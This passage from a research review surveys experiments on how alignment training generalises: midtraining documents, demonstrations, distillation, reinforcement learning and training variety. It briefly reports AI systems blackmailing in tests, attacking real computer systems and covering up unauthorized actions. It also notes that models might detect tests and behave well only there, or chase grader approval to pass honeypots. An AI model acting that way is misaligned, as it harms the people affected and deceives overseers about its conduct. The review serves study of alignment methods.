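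Some of this gain came from examples in the documents. The gain shrank in both models when the researchers removed documents that showed dispatchers following the two missing clauses and substituted descriptions of the same length. Other work on midtraining may have the same confound, because stories about well-behaved AI contain demonstrations as well as reasons, although the model reads them as stories and not as its own answers.

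In a second setting, Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4, with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. Models first read documents about eight of the rules, then trained on demonstrations of four. After the demonstrations, they followed the other four less often than before. Although these are programming rules rather than values, the result shows that demonstrating only some rules can make a model less likely to follow the rest.

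Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. When a model imitated ambiguous demonstrations and answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised charter choices by 34 percentage points compared with unrelated documents. The difference was only 8 points when the model learned from rewards on the same ambiguous task. Models that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit.

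This seems to contradict the persistence that Kutasov and colleagues found, but the rewards were different. Their reinforcement learning rewarded avoiding harm, which reinforced what the documents taught. In the dispatch task, following the charter and seeking profit earned the same reward, so training didn't favor the charter over profit.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a mostly negative result with a model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of fiction and articles in which AI systems behave well, another on the same amount of text about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on mathematics and coding, partly through reinforcement learning, without any safety training.

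On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed as expected. In more realistic conversations, the copy that had read about good behaviour and the copy that had read about bad behaviour usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

The documents in this experiment even explained why the AI chose one action over the other. Explanations alone were not enough, at least after this much training on other subjects. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents may simply have made AI alignment more salient. The experiment doesn't contradict the results of Li and colleagues, whose documents discussed a specific set of principles and preceded demonstrations of them.

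Google DeepMind adapted model spec midtraining to Gemini 3 Flash, then fine-tuned the model on conversations that showed the intended traits. The researchers found that these conversations effectively instilled traits that also held in unfamiliar situations. This supports using demonstrations with documents, and suggests that the demonstrations produce much of the effect.

### Dense feedback on the learner's own answers

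In all these experiments with demonstrations, the model received a signal on every token. Kirkby and O'Neill, who work at the AI company Baseten, also used a sparse signal in their experiment. Their constitution was a shortened version of Anthropic's that put safety before helpfulness and helpfulness before honesty.

The training prompts were about violence, incitement and privacy. In one of the nonsense questions in the test, a manager reports that developers accept 64% of an AI tool's code suggestions, a figure that rises by 8 points per quarter, and asks how to reorganise code review once it reaches 100%. A good answer points out that the rise will not continue in a straight line.

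A model could do well on such a test by rejecting every question, so Kirkby and O'Neill rewrote 50 other nonsense questions to make sense and checked that the models still answered them. They compared five methods.

| Method | Who wrote the training text | Signal | Better at rejecting nonsense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Learner | Score per token from a copy that sees the constitution | Yes |
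| Off-policy distillation | The copy that sees the constitution | Score per token from that copy | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Learner | One score per answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No |
| Fine-tuning after self-criticism | Learner, revising its answers | Every token of the revised answer | No |
| Fine-tuning after outside criticism | Learner, revising with Sonnet 4.6's feedback | Every token of the revised answer | No |

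On-policy distillation raised the 4-billion-parameter model to about the level of Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro on this test, without making it reject sensible questions. Kirkby and O'Neill conclude that neither dense feedback nor training on the learner's own answers is enough on its own.

Judging by the table, the combination isn't always enough either. In fine-tuning after self-criticism, the learner also wrote the text and received a signal on every token, but it did not improve. Its revised answers differed from what it would have written at first, and fine-tuning could only make their tokens more likely. On-policy distillation scored the learner's unrevised answers and could also make their tokens less likely. Either difference might explain the result.

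Because the sparse method also changed the teacher, a cleaner test of density would keep the teacher $\pi_T$ from on-policy distillation, add up its token scores and give the learner $\pi_\theta$ only the total:

$$R(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

Every token would then share one score. The teacher, the learner's attempts and the aim of the training would stay the same, so any difference in the result would come from density.

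The small test also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a model rejects half of 50 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The study appeared as a company's research post. Spotting nonsense is related to honesty, but no question required the model to give something up to be honest. Kirkby and O'Neill say they can't tell whether the model learned anything like a principle.

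Reinforcement learning can carry good behaviour into new situations, although it did not in the Baseten experiment. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI with rewards for beneficial traits in realistic situations. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas that the training did not cover, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

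In the experiments with science answers, by contrast, students picked up more of a teacher's disposition about harm by copying its answers than by receiving token scores on their own answers. But that disposition spread unintentionally through answers on unrelated subjects, while the Baseten teacher had the principles in its prompt and applied them to relevant questions.

### Variety and the choice of situations

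More varied training situations can help even when the added material is useless for the task. Kutasov and colleagues took reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request and, without changing the requests, added descriptions of tools the model never needed and longer, more varied system prompts. Misbehaviour in the honeypots then fell slightly but significantly faster during training.

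Without this variety, every safety lesson was a plain chat, so the model could learn to avoid harm only in chats. The tools made that pattern less reliable, much as changing the command names did in the box-pushing puzzle. They also made training a little more like the tests, in which the model did use tools, so the result doesn't show that every kind of variety would help.

A developer who can train on only a few situations has to choose which ones to use and what to teach in them. Gao and Wolitzky (2026) study this choice with an economic model in *Training for Alignment*. An agent starts with a bias, and a trainer prescribes its actions in some situations. The agent then adopts a new bias that minimises a weighted average of its losses under its old and new preferences. It does as it was taught in the trained situations and follows the new bias everywhere else.

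A simplified example shows one of their main results. Suppose the shop's assistant exaggerates the quality of every product by 1 unit. Training covers a share $s$ of the products and teaches the assistant to exaggerate by $a$ there. If losses are squared errors and the old and new preferences count equally, the exaggeration on all other products becomes

$$b = (1-s) + sa$$

If training covers a fifth of the products and teaches perfect accuracy ($a=0$), the assistant still exaggerates the other products' quality by $b=0.8$, and the average squared error is $0.8 \times 0.8^2 \approx 0.51$. If training instead overcorrects, teaching the assistant to understate quality by half a unit ($a=-0.5$), $b$ falls to 0.7 and the average squared error falls to $0.2 \times 0.5^2 + 0.8 \times 0.7^2 \approx 0.44$.

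Overcorrection is a risky way to teach honesty, since understating quality also misleads customers. Whether it helps also depends on how the bias can change, and the example assumes that the agent has a single bias for all products. If the agent could have any pattern of biases, such as exaggerating only about insurance, training on some products would not affect the others, and overcorrection would only add errors. Gao and Wolitzky also show that under more pessimistic assumptions, undercorrection or even no training can be best.

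Real models seem to fall between these extremes. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He added that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

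Lindsey's judgement was based on experience, not a controlled experiment. It is still important evidence, because it came from the same company as *Teaching Claude Why*, seven months later. It is also compatible with that paper, because a method can greatly reduce blackmail in tests the model was never trained on and still fail in situations that differ in other ways.

### What else changed in each comparison

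Few of these experiments isolate one property of guidance. For each property, the table lists the most direct comparison and the main reason to doubt it.

| Property | Most direct comparison | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Refusals with reasoning: 30 million tokens against 85 million | Misbehaviour was already down to 3%, so little room remained |
| Content | Explained rules against more specific rules of the same length | The largest differences were in reasoning, not actions |
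| Variety | The same harmful requests with and without extra tools and system prompts | The additions made training more like the tests |
| Whose attempts | Token scores on the learner's answers against the teacher's answers | One small model and 50 test questions |

No evidence isolates the effect of the density of guidance, because the only comparison, in the Baseten experiment, also changed the teacher. The evidence on the content of guidance is the strongest. Several teams, using different models, found that a model learns more from the same actions when it also learns the principles behind them. But the teams that tested documents without suitable demonstrations found much weaker effects.

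The tests are another source of doubt. OpenAI notes that documents about AI alignment could make a model better at detecting tests, so that it behaves better in them but no differently elsewhere. A model whose only goal is its grader's approval could also pass the honeypots.
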